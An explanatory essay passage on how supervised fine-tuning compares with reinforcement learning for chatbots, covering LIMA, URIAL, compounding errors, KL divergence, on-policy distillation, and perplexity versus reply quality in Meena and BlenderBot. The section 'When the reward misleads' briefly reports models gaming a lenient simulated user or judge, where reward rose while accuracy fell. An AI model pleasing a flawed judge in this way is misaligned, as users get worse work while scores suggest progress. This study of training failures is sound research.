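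In one test, the user asked where the inventor of a time machine would go first, then asked for the answer as a fictional essay. The original model mostly repeated what it had already written about the Apollo 11 landing. The model retrained on 30 dialogues wrote a story about meeting Imhotep in ancient Egypt. Zhou and colleagues argue that so few dialogues cannot have taught the model most of what it knows about conversation, so it must have learned that in pretraining. The inference is reasonable, though it depends on ten conversations that the researchers graded themselves.

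They also tried to find out what makes a set of examples good. For this they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the replies for helpfulness from 1 to 6:

- **Quality.** With 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, filtering for quality and style raised the average grade by 0.5.
- **Diversity.** Filtered Stack Exchange examples also beat 2,000 from wikiHow, which are equally polished but all answer "how to" questions. The researchers credit the variety of the prompts, and concede that the two sources may differ in other ways.
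- **Quantity.** Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold made no clear difference.

The last result is the boldest and the least certain, because it rests on one model's ratings of helpfulness, which could level off while accuracy was still improving. Perplexity was no better a guide to quality, so the researchers chose LIMA's final version by reading its replies.

### Prompting a base model instead

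If fine-tuning only selects a style, a good prompt should be able to do the same. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues first looked at what fine-tuning changes. They had chat models write replies with greedy decoding and checked how highly the corresponding base model ranked each token in the same context. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Across three pairs of models, two of them fine-tuned with SFT alone, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were words like "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and the differences were largest near the start of a reply.

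This is limited evidence because the base model always continued the chat model's words, so it never had to produce the right opening on its own. A few tokens can also change the whole reply. In a reply of 200 tokens, 5% is ten tokens, and if one of them is an early "cannot", the user gets a refusal instead of an answer.

In a second, more direct experiment, Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed 671-word prompt, URIAL, with general instructions for an assistant and three example exchanges. The example replies open by engaging with the question, usually go on to a numbered list and end with a short summary. In one exchange, a user asks how best to torture a friend who stole their money, and the reply comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better. A base model given this prompt followed by a new message replies in the same manner.

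Two OpenAI models graded replies to 1,000 requests on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. These are the average scores out of 5:

| Base model | With URIAL | Fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 4.33 | 4.46 (SFT), 4.47 (SFT and RL) |
| Mistral-7b | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70b | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RL) |

The URIAL prompt did better than fine-tuning for the two stronger base models and slightly worse for the weakest. Fine-tuning may have caused Mistral to lose some knowledge. With URIAL, Mistral correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the fine-tuned version denied it. A prompt with plainly worded examples and no general instructions scored only 3.18 on Llama-2-7b, so presentation greatly affected the scores, at least with these judges.

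*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on more base models, using MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. On the first turn, URIAL came close to the developers' own fine-tuned versions but matched them only for Llama-2-70b and Mistral-7b, both of which Lin and colleagues had already used. On the second turn, it was significantly worse for every model. The paper suggests this is because the prompt contains no conversation longer than one exchange. LIMA had the same weakness before 30 dialogues were added to its training data, so base models apparently need some examples to bring out their ability to hold a conversation.

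### Filtered imitation as a kind of reinforcement learning

There is also theoretical support for this view. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) build on older work in RL to show that likelihood is connected to quality when the examples have been filtered. This answers the complaint that the two are unrelated.

Take one message. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives to a reply y, and q(y) the probability of that reply from the source of the examples, which may be a group of people or another model. A judge gives each reply a reward R(y), which is 1 if the reply is good and 0 if it is bad. The model's expected reward J is then the total probability of its good replies, and it can also be written as an average over the source's replies:

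J = Σ π(y) R(y) = Σ q(y) · [π(y)/q(y)] · R(y)

This assumes that the source could have produced anything the model might write. For any positive number z, z is at least 1 + log z. Putting π/q in place of z gives

J ≥ Σ q(y) R(y) [1 + log(π(y)/q(y))] = Σ q(y) R(y) log π(y) + constant

The constant does not depend on the model. The remaining sum is proportional to the average log-likelihood of the source's replies after filtering out the bad ones. SFT on the filtered replies maximises this average, so it raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

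Filtering would fix the problem in the earlier example of the user whose dog had died, where 30% of people sent a dismissive reply. If developers delete those replies, the model with the lowest loss always replies kindly and gets the full reward of 1. The bound is then 0.7 × (1 + log(1/0.7)), or about 0.95, which is close to the actual reward.

It is less informative when the model has moved further from its source:

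| True ratio π/q | Ratio according to the bound, 1 + log(π/q) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.39 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 2.39 |
| 10 | 3.30 |

The two columns agree only when the model and the source give a reply the same probability. If the model makes a good reply four times as likely as the source did, the reply contributes four times as much to the expected reward but only 2.39 times as much to the bound. As training moves the model further from the source, we can infer less about its reward from its likelihood.

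Qin and Springenberg illustrate the limits of training only on good examples with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right one always does. The source of the training data pulls them at random and averages 0.75. Keeping only the successful pulls leaves two right pulls for every left one, so SFT produces a model that pulls right two-thirds of the time and averages 5/6, or about 0.83. The model falls short of the best possible score of 1 because the filter discards the evidence that the left lever sometimes fails. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the same limitation, that training without negative examples keeps the model near its source until somebody collects new samples. If the developers let the new model pull the levers and filter again, its average rises to 0.9, then to 0.94 after another round, but the model is then learning from judgements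 of its own behaviour.

*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how closely SFT resembles RL when rewards are 0 or 1. If K out of N sampled replies succeed, the simplest RL update points in the same direction as the SFT update on the K successes and is K/N times as large. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that ordinary SFT is equivalent to a form of inverse RL, in which a model infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Both results support imitating good examples, but they depend on someone having chosen the successful replies or the experts well.

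*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) uses similar algebra to criticise the objective. It treats SFT as RL on the model's own samples, where a sample that matches the demonstration earns a reward inversely proportional to the demonstration's probability. The reward is 2 if the model gave the demonstration a probability of 0.5, and 1,000 if it gave it 0.001. The proposed correction, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies the loss by the probability so that improbable demonstrations no longer dominate.

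Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared this method with their own version, which adds a penalty for moving away from the base model. Each method had the same 10,000 examples in each subject, and the scores are average accuracy in per cent:

| Training | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.6 | 31.4 |
| SFT | 16.7 | 33.4 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 27.8 | 29.2 |
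| Anchored fine-tuning | 28.8 | 42.0 |

The examples were identical, so data quality cannot explain the differences. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also kept the examples fixed. Their method shows a copy of the model the correct response and uses that copy's probabilities as the target, so that reasonable alternative wordings keep some probability. The method beat SFT on average for all four models they tried, but only by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

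Neither study tested open-ended conversation, and a change that helps with mathematics can make a chatbot worse. Qin and Springenberg's improvement on SFT gives more weight to examples that the model has come to favour. It raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 56.7% to 66.7% with the same 1,000 examples. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later applied this method to another model. Accuracy on the same competition rose from 11.25% to 17.64%, but the score on a test of following instructions fell from 73.94 to 43.92. A method that limits each update did slightly better at the mathematics and kept the instruction score at 73.03.

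### Later tests of the hypothesis

LIMA's evidence consisted mostly of people's preferences between replies, but preferences can favour a much less accurate model. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's dataset and others on 1,000 examples of a particular task. On school mathematics problems, the LIMA-trained model got 14.7% right and the task-specific model 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's judging instructions, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the task-specific model's only 0.24%. On questions that needed several steps of factual reasoning, GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model.

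Raghavendra and colleagues then examined how mistakes changed as the number of examples grew. Formatting errors largely disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500 mathematics examples. They conclude that the hypothesis may hold for style but is at best an oversimplification for everything else.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reached a similar result with a different method. It isolated the part of fine-tuning that only alters the final choice of words and added that part to a base model. This alone reduced the model's score for toxic language to zero, but its accuracy on mathematics reached only 14%, and it still did worse than the fully trained model on both mathematics and factual questions.

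Defenders can reply that these tests mostly concern skills that LIMA's examples were never meant to teach. Lin and colleagues had already said that fine-tuning may still be necessary for coding and mathematics. Even in mathematics, a few examples can greatly improve a model that is already strong enough. Plain SFT on 1,000 carefully chosen worked solutions raised one model's score from 26.7% to the 56.7% that Qin and Springenberg report. However, that model had already had instruction training, and another model trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6%.

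*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) offers a more ambitious reply by restating the hypothesis in terms of how much information must be added to a pretrained model for it to do a task well. It measures this as the length of the shortest program that achieves that performance. For mathematics, translation and following instructions, a few kilobytes could be enough. URIAL's prompt, roughly four kilobytes of text, is a program of this kind.

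The restated claim is easier to defend because it is weaker. A short program may exist but take a great deal of training to find, and it may involve more than style. The same study found that after pretraining, strong performance often required programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Further training cut this to less than a kilobyte, which is a large contribution from a stage that is said only to select a format.

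The hypothesis holds in part for conversation. A strong base model needs few examples to adopt an assistant's manner and keep track of a discussion, but users also want correct answers, and the evidence favours more training for that. Zhou and colleagues warned that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could produce a weak reply.

### What became of LIMA's recipe

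Developers have kept LIMA's emphasis on selection but not its small scale. Amazon's open recipe uses nine million examples, 9,000 times as many as LIMA. Zhou and colleagues foresaw that hand-picked sets would not spread partly because writing the examples takes great mental effort. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI agents that carry out research, describes two ways around this. Developers can take successful examples from a stronger model, or repeatedly fine-tune a model on data it produced.

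SFT is also now less often the last training step. Jiang and colleagues found that projects increasingly combined it with RL between 2023 and 2025. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) gives some support for combining the two. In experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, a minimal set of examples showing only the required structure was enough for SFT, and RL then improved the reasoning.

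Some developers now describe SFT in terms close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Xiaomi trained a model to operate apps on a screen and, according to the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), used SFT to get a stable model that followed the required format for actions and reasoning before RL.

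## The case for learning from judgements of the model's own replies

Developers who follow SFT with RL usually hold a third view, that imitation is not enough and a chatbot also has to practise by writing replies and having them judged. Researchers call this on-policy training because the model learns from text it has just produced.

Supporters of this approach make four claims: a model trained by imitation copes badly with its own mistakes; SFT rewards only the exact wording of the training reply; maximising likelihood teaches the model to copy bad human behaviour as well as good; and a good reply is easier to recognise than to write. Some of these claims have held up better than others.

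### Compounding errors

Suppose a user wants help planning a birthday dinner for Sam, and the chatbot wrongly assumes that Sam is a child. Its next two replies suggest fish fingers and then a magician. The demonstrations contain no conversation like this, because a human writer would not have made the first mistake. SFT therefore gave the model no practice in recovering from it.

If the chatbot has a 2% chance of such a slip on each turn, the chance of at least one in 20 turns is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If it recovers immediately after each slip, a 20-turn conversation contains 0.4 bad replies on average. If every reply after the first slip is also bad, the average is 3.7. Over 40 turns, these averages rise to 0.8 and 12.8.

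Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general rule, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier for any learner that copies an expert. Let T be the number of steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let ε be the learner's error rate in situations that the expert gets into. Then

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

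With 20 turns and a 2% error rate, the bound allows up to eight extra bad replies. On some tasks, the number of errors does grow with the square of the length.

Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act and then asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached. The learner retrains with these answers added to its data, and the cycle repeats. For a chatbot, a person would read the conversation about Sam and write the next reply, perhaps "Sorry, how old is Sam?" Up to a constant, the extra loss is then at most uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong step can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If mistakes are easy to repair, this bound grows in proportion to the conversation's length, T. If one mistake can ruin the whole conversation, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the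 worst case, being able to ask the expert questions does not help.

The squared bound may also overstate how badly SFT performs. It comes from an analysis that counts mistakes, whereas SFT minimises a logarithmic loss. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed that loss for models capable of copying the expert exactly. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator's shortfall grows only in proportion to the length of the task, and on-policy correction cannot improve on this without further assumptions. People are less consistent, and with a variable expert the shortfall can again grow with the square of the length, unless mistakes are repairable. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the shortfall as a share of the possible reward. Results for text generation were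 similar but less clear-cut.

Early experiments on language models gave conflicting results. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had models continue either human text or their own. Quality was somewhat lower after the models' own text, but the drop was limited and did not seem to grow as the text went on. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) used a measure based on the imitation bound and found that errors do accumulate. It also showed that perplexity does not capture this, as one would expect, since perplexity is always computed with human text as the context.

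Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested larger models on a simple task with clear right answers. On every turn, the model had to look up a word's number in a list and add it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors there were, the worse the model did on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history but still did worse when it contained errors.

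Qwen3 models that had learned through RL to think before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. RL may have trained the models to get the answer right rather than continue the pattern in their context. Or the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models that do not think first, so RL cannot be the full explanation.

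*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises earlier work by Laban and colleagues as showing that models that go wrong in a conversation do not recover. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of test, in which a user reveals a task bit by bit instead of all at once. All five models scored lower this way, by between 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B) on a scale of 0 to 1. The researchers then replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the final answer again.

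Blanking the models' earlier replies raised the average score only from 0.550 to 0.577, whereas it should have recovered most of the loss if those replies were the main problem. The effects were large in both directions on tasks with a right answer, where blanking fixed 50.9% of the failures and spoiled 14.7% of the successes. It helped with calling software functions and hurt with writing code, where earlier drafts are presumably useful. Some answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway, but in 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, blanking beat trying again by 0.358. A model's earlier replies can therefore make a conversation fail, though they explain only part of why long conversations go wrong.

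Training a model on conversations it conducts itself seems to help. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to tutor a simulated student in mathematics. RL on fixed conversation histories, where the model wrote only the next reply, raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0%. RL on whole conversations that the model conducted itself raised it to 89.3%. The advantage is uncertain because there were only three runs and the 89.3% result had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Both methods used RL, so the comparison tests the effect of training on the model's own conversations but does not measure SFT.

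SFT does not ensure that the examples cover the mistakes a particular model makes. The strongest version of this claim, in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026), is that under SFT "the model never learns to recover from failure". That goes too far, because demonstrations can include apologies and corrections, and pretraining text is full of people changing their minds.

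### The two gradients

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and the gradient gives the direction of each step. Write ∇ log p(y | x) for the direction that makes reply y to message x more likely. The two methods then look like this:

SFT step = average over human replies of ∇ log p(y | x)

RL step = average over the model's replies of r(x, y) · ∇ log p(y | x)

Here r is the reward. SFT raises the probability of every reply in the dataset with equal weight, while RL raises the probability of the model's own replies in proportion to their reward.

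The first formula, for SFT, is a special case of the second, for RL, with the inverse-probability reward that *On the Generalization of SFT* criticised. The RL average weights each reply by p, the probability that the model produces it. If the demonstration gets a reward of 1/p and every other reply gets 0, the reward cancels the demonstration's weight and leaves the SFT step, as Jiang and colleagues also show.

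Suppose a user writes, "My flight's been cancelled and I'm stuck here," and, to keep the arithmetic short, that the model has only three possible replies. A judge gives the first two a reward of 1 and the third a reward of 0. The last two columns show how strongly each method pushes up or down the score that the model converts into each reply's probability.

| Reply | Probability | SFT push | RL push |
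|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh no, which airline?" (the demonstration) | 0.02 | +0.98 | +0.018 |
| "That's awful. Who were you flying with?" | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.088 |
| "Flights get cancelled all the time." | 0.88 | −0.88 | −0.106 |

If p is the probability the model gives a reply, SFT pushes the demonstration up by 1 − p and every other reply down by p. RL pushes each reply by p times its reward minus the average reward of 0.12. The second reply is as good as the demonstration, and RL raises both, but SFT pushes the second reply down because the demonstration's writer happened to word it differently.

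The problem is usually less severe for SFT than this example suggests. In a large dataset, some people will use the second wording, so the training updates partly cancel. Filtering out the bad replies brings the methods even closer, as Qin and Springenberg showed with their lower bound.

The table also shows that SFT is better at teaching replies the model would hardly ever write. It pushes the demonstration up more than 50 times as hard as RL does. RL can only reward what the model produces. If a good reply has a probability of 0.001 and the model writes 16 replies to a message, the chance that the good one appears is 1.6%. When every reply scores zero, the model learns nothing, which Verma calls the cold-start problem. This is a strong reason to run SFT first, even for developers who expect most of the improvement to come from RL.

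### Dropping the worse half

A user writes, "I didn't get the job." Half the demonstrators console them, and the other half advise them to ask for feedback and apply elsewhere. A likelihood-trained model that fits these demonstrations perfectly will also do each half the time. If nearly all users want comfort first after bad news, the model will reply wrongly about half the time, and more data of the same kind will not help.

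A reward can break the tie. The usual RL objective rewards good replies and charges β times the reverse KL for moving away from the starting model. Zeng and colleagues give the solution:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

Suppose a model starts out consoling in half its replies and advising in the other half, and consoling gets a reward of 1 and advising 0. After training, the model consoles 73% of the time with β at 1, 88% with β at 0.5, and more than 99% with β at 0.2. SFT has no comparable setting, so developers would have to remove the advice from the dataset to get the same result.

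The direction of the KL divergence explains only part of this contrast. Researchers often say that SFT minimises forward KL, which covers everything people say, while RL minimises reverse KL, which settles on part of it. But both divergences are zero for an exact copy, so a model that could match people perfectly would console half the time under either one. The preference for one half of the replies over the other comes from the reward.

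The direction matters when the model cannot make an exact copy. Suppose a weak model tends to confuse the two kinds of reply and produce sentences like "I'm so sorry, update your CV", which people write only once in a thousand times. These are the divergences for three possible models:

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of people | 0 | 0 |
| Always consoles | infinite | 0.69 |
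| Consoles 25%, advises 25%, confuses them 50% | 0.69 | 2.76 |

Suppose half of the human replies to a message console and half give advice, and a model cannot match this distribution exactly. Minimizing forward KL favours a model that covers both kinds of reply, even if it also produces confused mixtures of them. Minimizing reverse KL equally favours a model that always consoles or one that always gives advice, because each writes only replies that a person would write. Reverse KL can therefore make a weak model more coherent, but choosing between consoling and advising requires a judgement of which reply is better.

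RL can also exaggerate the judge's preferences. Suppose 60% of raters prefer consolation to advice. Under the standard model of preferences, consolation then scores 0.41 points higher. With β at 0.1, RL produces a chatbot that consoles 98% of the time. The 40% who prefer advice almost never get it, unless the judge can predict from the message which reply each person prefers.

### Judging and writing

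Most people can tell that "At least you have another grandmother" is a terrible thing to say to someone whose grandmother has died, but far fewer can write a reply that helps. If judging replies is easier than writing them, a model might learn more from the same amount of human effort by first learning to judge replies.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, examined this idea by asking why training a chatbot with a reward model usually produces a better model than using DPO to train it directly on human choices. This is puzzling because the reward model is itself learned from those choices, so its scores add no information and may lose some.

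"Likelihood" in their title means the probability that a model gives to the raters' choices, such as preferring reply A to reply B. SFT instead maximises the probability of human replies. The experiments therefore compare two ways of using judgements, and do not directly show how much either improves on imitation.

Swamy and colleagues proved that training directly on human preference pairs and training through a reward model give the same result if the reward model and the chatbot can represent the same preferences and training is perfect. They then compared the two in practice, using Pythia models that write summaries. Both groups of models started from the same SFT version, used the same human choices and trained with DPO, so only the training pairs differed. One group trained on the original pairs. For the other, the model wrote 25 new summaries of each text, a reward model ranked them,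 and the best and worst became a new pair. The on-policy models, which trained on their own summaries, had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, as judged by GPT-4o, and the gap stayed about the same when the amount of human data changed.

Extra practice does not explain the benefit of on-policy training, because nearly tripling the number of texts used for it barely changed the results. A wider range of data for the reward model was not essential either, since on-policy training still improved the DPO model when all the human-style comparisons came from one narrow source. Swamy and colleagues also doubt that the models were learning to recover from mistakes, because a language model cannot delete a word it has already written. This objection is stronger for summaries than for conversation, where a chatbot can correct itself on its next turn.

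They favour the explanation that judging a text is simpler than writing one. A writer has to choose well at every token, while a judge gives one score to the finished text. Reward models much smaller than the writer picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the writer's size. Separate reward models also predicted unseen human choices better than models whose score had to be the sum of their token log-probabilities, which is how DPO scores a chatbot's replies. If the judge is simple, the writer only has to search among behaviours that some simple judge would score highest.

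If this explanation is right, on-policy training should lose its advantage when writing becomes as easy as judging, or judging as hard as writing. To test the first case, the models wrote summaries of only two words, and the advantage shrank to about 1 point at most. To test the second, summaries were scored by how many words of a particular human summary they contained in the same order. A judge would need to know that human summary, and anyone who knew it could write it out. On-policy training brought no improvement in this test.

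These are good tests because the theory could have failed them. They cover only short summaries, though, and the advantage could be larger or smaller in conversation. Swamy and colleagues expect it to be larger in exchanges of several turns, where planning makes writing harder. But some qualities of conversation are also hard to judge. A rater can immediately spot a condescending sentence but can't tell from a transcript whether advice about a marriage was good.

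A model gains from training on its own replies only if something distinguishes the good ones from the bad. The SPIN method treats each demonstration as the better reply and the model's own reply as the worse one. In its simplest form, it provably gives the same average update as SFT. Pushing down all of the model's replies equally has no effect on average, because probabilities must add up to 1.

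### When the reward misleads

A model trained against a poor judge learns to please that judge. This is a problem with both LLM judges and simulated users. Besides the maths tutor, Wang and colleagues trained a model to help a simulated user revise a document, and scored it on how closely the final text matched a target. After the model trained with an ordinary simulated user, its score fell from 32.2 to 26.1 and its output grew from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000. The researchers attribute this to the simulated user, which tended to accept bad edits and give away the right answer. In one of Verma's own runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

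Wang and colleagues fixed their simulated user by applying SFT on 16,028 editing conversations, and the assistant's score rose to 34.6. In the mathematics task, the same method raised accuracy from 89.3% to 91.5%. Likelihood suits this job because a simulated user should behave as users do, including their stubbornness and confusion. However, the conversations came from a larger language model playing the user, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the assistant would perform with people.

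Critics also say that RL makes a model repetitive. Jiang and colleagues list several methods for preventing entropy collapse, in which a model puts nearly all the probability on a few choices, and Verma describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. The job-rejection example shows how this can happen even with an honest judge. But RL doesn't always make a model repetitive, and SFT can make it more so, as Karouzos and colleagues found with Olmo 3.

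### On-policy distillation

A model can also practise on its own text without a reward for the finished reply. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a reply and a stronger teacher model gives every token a score:

score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a word a probability of 0.2, the score is +0.69 if the teacher would have given it 0.4, and −3.00 if the teacher would have given it 0.01. Averaged over the student's text, the score is minus the reverse KL from student to teacher, so raising it in training moves the student closer to the teacher. This is in effect DAgger with a larger model as the expert, so no person has to comment on every conversation.

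Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation*, compared ways to continue after SFT. These are average scores, in per cent, on three sets of competition mathematics problems:

| Further training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 45.9 |
| More SFT, on the teacher's text | 35.7 | 38.8 |
| Forward KL, on the student's text | 46.1 | 49.7 |
| On-policy distillation (reverse KL, on the student's text) | 47.3 | 49.3 |

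More imitation made both students worse, while both methods that used the student's own text made them better. The direction of the KL divergence hardly mattered, which supports the argument about compounding errors more than the one about forward and reverse KL. The comparison is imperfect because the forward-KL method also gave the student the teacher's probabilities for several alternative tokens, which plain SFT does not.

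On-policy distillation can also fail when the student starts out weak. With an 8B student that had received only a third as much SFT, it lowered the average score from 36.5 to 34.8, while forward KL on the student's text raised it to 40.9. Lowering a bad token's probability raises the alternatives in proportion to the probability they already have, so a good token with almost none gains almost nothing. Jia and colleagues' method, which uses forward KL wherever the student's token scores zero or less and the usual update elsewhere, reached 43.1 from the same start.

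The approach also takes little computing. Verma cites a report from the Qwen team that it reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the computing RL needed. For developers who already have a good teacher model, this considerably weakens the case for using a reward, at least in subjects like mathematics.

However, the teacher is less reliable on the student's text than on its own. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) found that the teacher's predictions drift further as the student's text gets longer, and that its scores consistently penalise the student's wording but offer little useful guidance. A student can also inherit the teacher's faults. If the teacher answers every sad message with the same stock reassurance, distillation will reward the student for doing the same. Correcting that requires a judge who can tell that the reassurance is a bad reply.

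## Does predicting human replies better make conversation better?

Judges of conversation are expensive, and models learn to exploit them. Recorded human replies are plentiful, and measuring how well a model predicts them requires no judge. If better prediction reliably led to better conversation, developers could improve chatbots just by lowering perplexity. Google researchers found strong support for this link in 2020, but other groups have since lowered perplexity without improving the replies, or improved the replies while perplexity rose.

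### Meena

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Meena was trained only to predict the next token in 40 billion words of filtered social media conversations. Crowdworkers judged whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other messages. The researchers averaged the percentages of sensible and specific replies to get the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA).

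Without the question about specificity, dull chatbots would have scored well. A trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot of the period. On SSA, which averages sensibleness and specificity, the program scored only 35%, compared with DialoGPT's 51%.

Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of Meena, varying the number of layers, the length of training and other settings. They collected 100 conversations with each version, all at least 14 turns long. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA between versions in these conversations, and 94% on a fixed set of 1,477 short contexts. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, had an SSA of 72%, compared with 86% for people talking to each other. The researchers suggested that lowering perplexity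 further could close this gap, although they did not know whether the trend would continue.

All the versions used the same data, vocabulary and decoding method, so the correlation is good evidence that, other things being equal, predicting human replies better made Meena more sensible and specific. The comparison with people is less controlled because participants knew whether they were talking to a chatbot or a person, and the researchers note that users sometimes say odd things to test a chatbot's limits.

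Decoding also made a large difference. Meena normally sampled 20 replies and sent the most likely one, which gave an SSA about 10 points higher than sending a single sample. Sampling only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, at a slightly higher temperature, then raised the best version's SSA from 72% to 74%, and a rule against repeating earlier turns raised it to 79%. These last two changes closed half the gap with people without changing the model's perplexity.

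### BlenderBot

*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced Facebook's BlenderBot a few months later, shows the effect of decoding even more clearly. Beam search made BlenderBot's replies short, averaging 9.5 tokens, compared with 18 for people talking to each other. When the researchers forced the same 2.7-billion-parameter model to write at least 20 tokens per reply, crowdworkers found the conversations with longer replies more engaging in 83% of comparisons.

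They also compared the chatbot's conversations with conversations between people. The perplexities below are averages over four sets of dialogues:

| Model | Perplexity | Minimum reply length | Preferred to human conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B, before fine-tuning | 13.71 | 20 tokens | 36% |
| 2.7B, fine-tuned | 8.98 | none | 21% |
| 2.7B, fine-tuned | 8.98 | 20 tokens | 49% |
| 9.4B, fine-tuned | 8.59 | 20 tokens | 45% |

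Fine-tuning on conversations that displayed personality, knowledge and empathy lowered perplexity and raised the rating by 13 points. The rule on length raised the rating by 28 points. The largest model predicted human replies best but was no more engaging than the smaller one, which won 56% of direct comparisons. The researchers could not explain this, but the gap is small, and the two models did about equally well against Meena when the question was which chatbot sounded more human.

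These ratings are consistent with Meena's correlation, which was measured with decoding fixed. But they limit its practical value, because a developer who judged BlenderBot by perplexity alone would have missed the decoding change that affected the ratings most.

### Training past the lowest loss

Fine-tuning runs that make several passes, or epochs, through the same examples pose a harder problem for the idea that better prediction improves conversation. Developers usually keep some examples out of training and measure the loss on those. When this held-out loss starts to rise, the model is fitting peculiarities of its training examples, and the textbook advice is to stop training.

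OpenAI trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 epochs, even though their held-out loss was lowest after one, because further training improved both the reward model's scores and people's preference ratings. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern with LIMA. Its perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose during training, and so did ChatGPT's grades for its replies. They describe the two as uncorrelated in the main text, but report in the appendix that replies improved as prediction got worse.

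More recent studies of other tasks found similar results. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) fine-tuned models to act as agents by copying a teacher model. In 10 of 11 runs, held-out loss was lowest after the first epoch, yet the most successful version always came from the third epoch or later. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) examined 75 runs, mostly in mathematics. Keeping the saved version with the lowest held-out loss gave accuracy 0.76 percentage points lower than keeping the last version. The difference is small, but its 95% confidence interval (0.22 to 1.32 points) excludes zero.

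A model can become worse at prediction and better at replying because the loss penalises certainty. In the earlier example of the user whose dog had died, 70% of people sent a kind reply. A model that matched that percentage had a loss of 0.61, while one that was kind 99% of the time had a loss of 1.39. Repeated passes over the training data probably have a similar effect by making the model surer of the reply it already favours. If that reply is good, users benefit, but the loss rises because other people in the held-out data replied differently.

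A model that is too sure of one reply after SFT can improve less in later RL, because it rarely produces other replies for RL to reward. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that extra epochs of SFT raised both the scores after SFT and the held-out loss, and that models with a higher loss then gained less from RL.

### When loss is a good guide

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) provides the best evidence on why these studies disagree. The three researchers work at Baseten, which sells AI infrastructure. They fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on four tasks from Baseten's customers and had GPT-5.5 grade the output using criteria the customers had approved.

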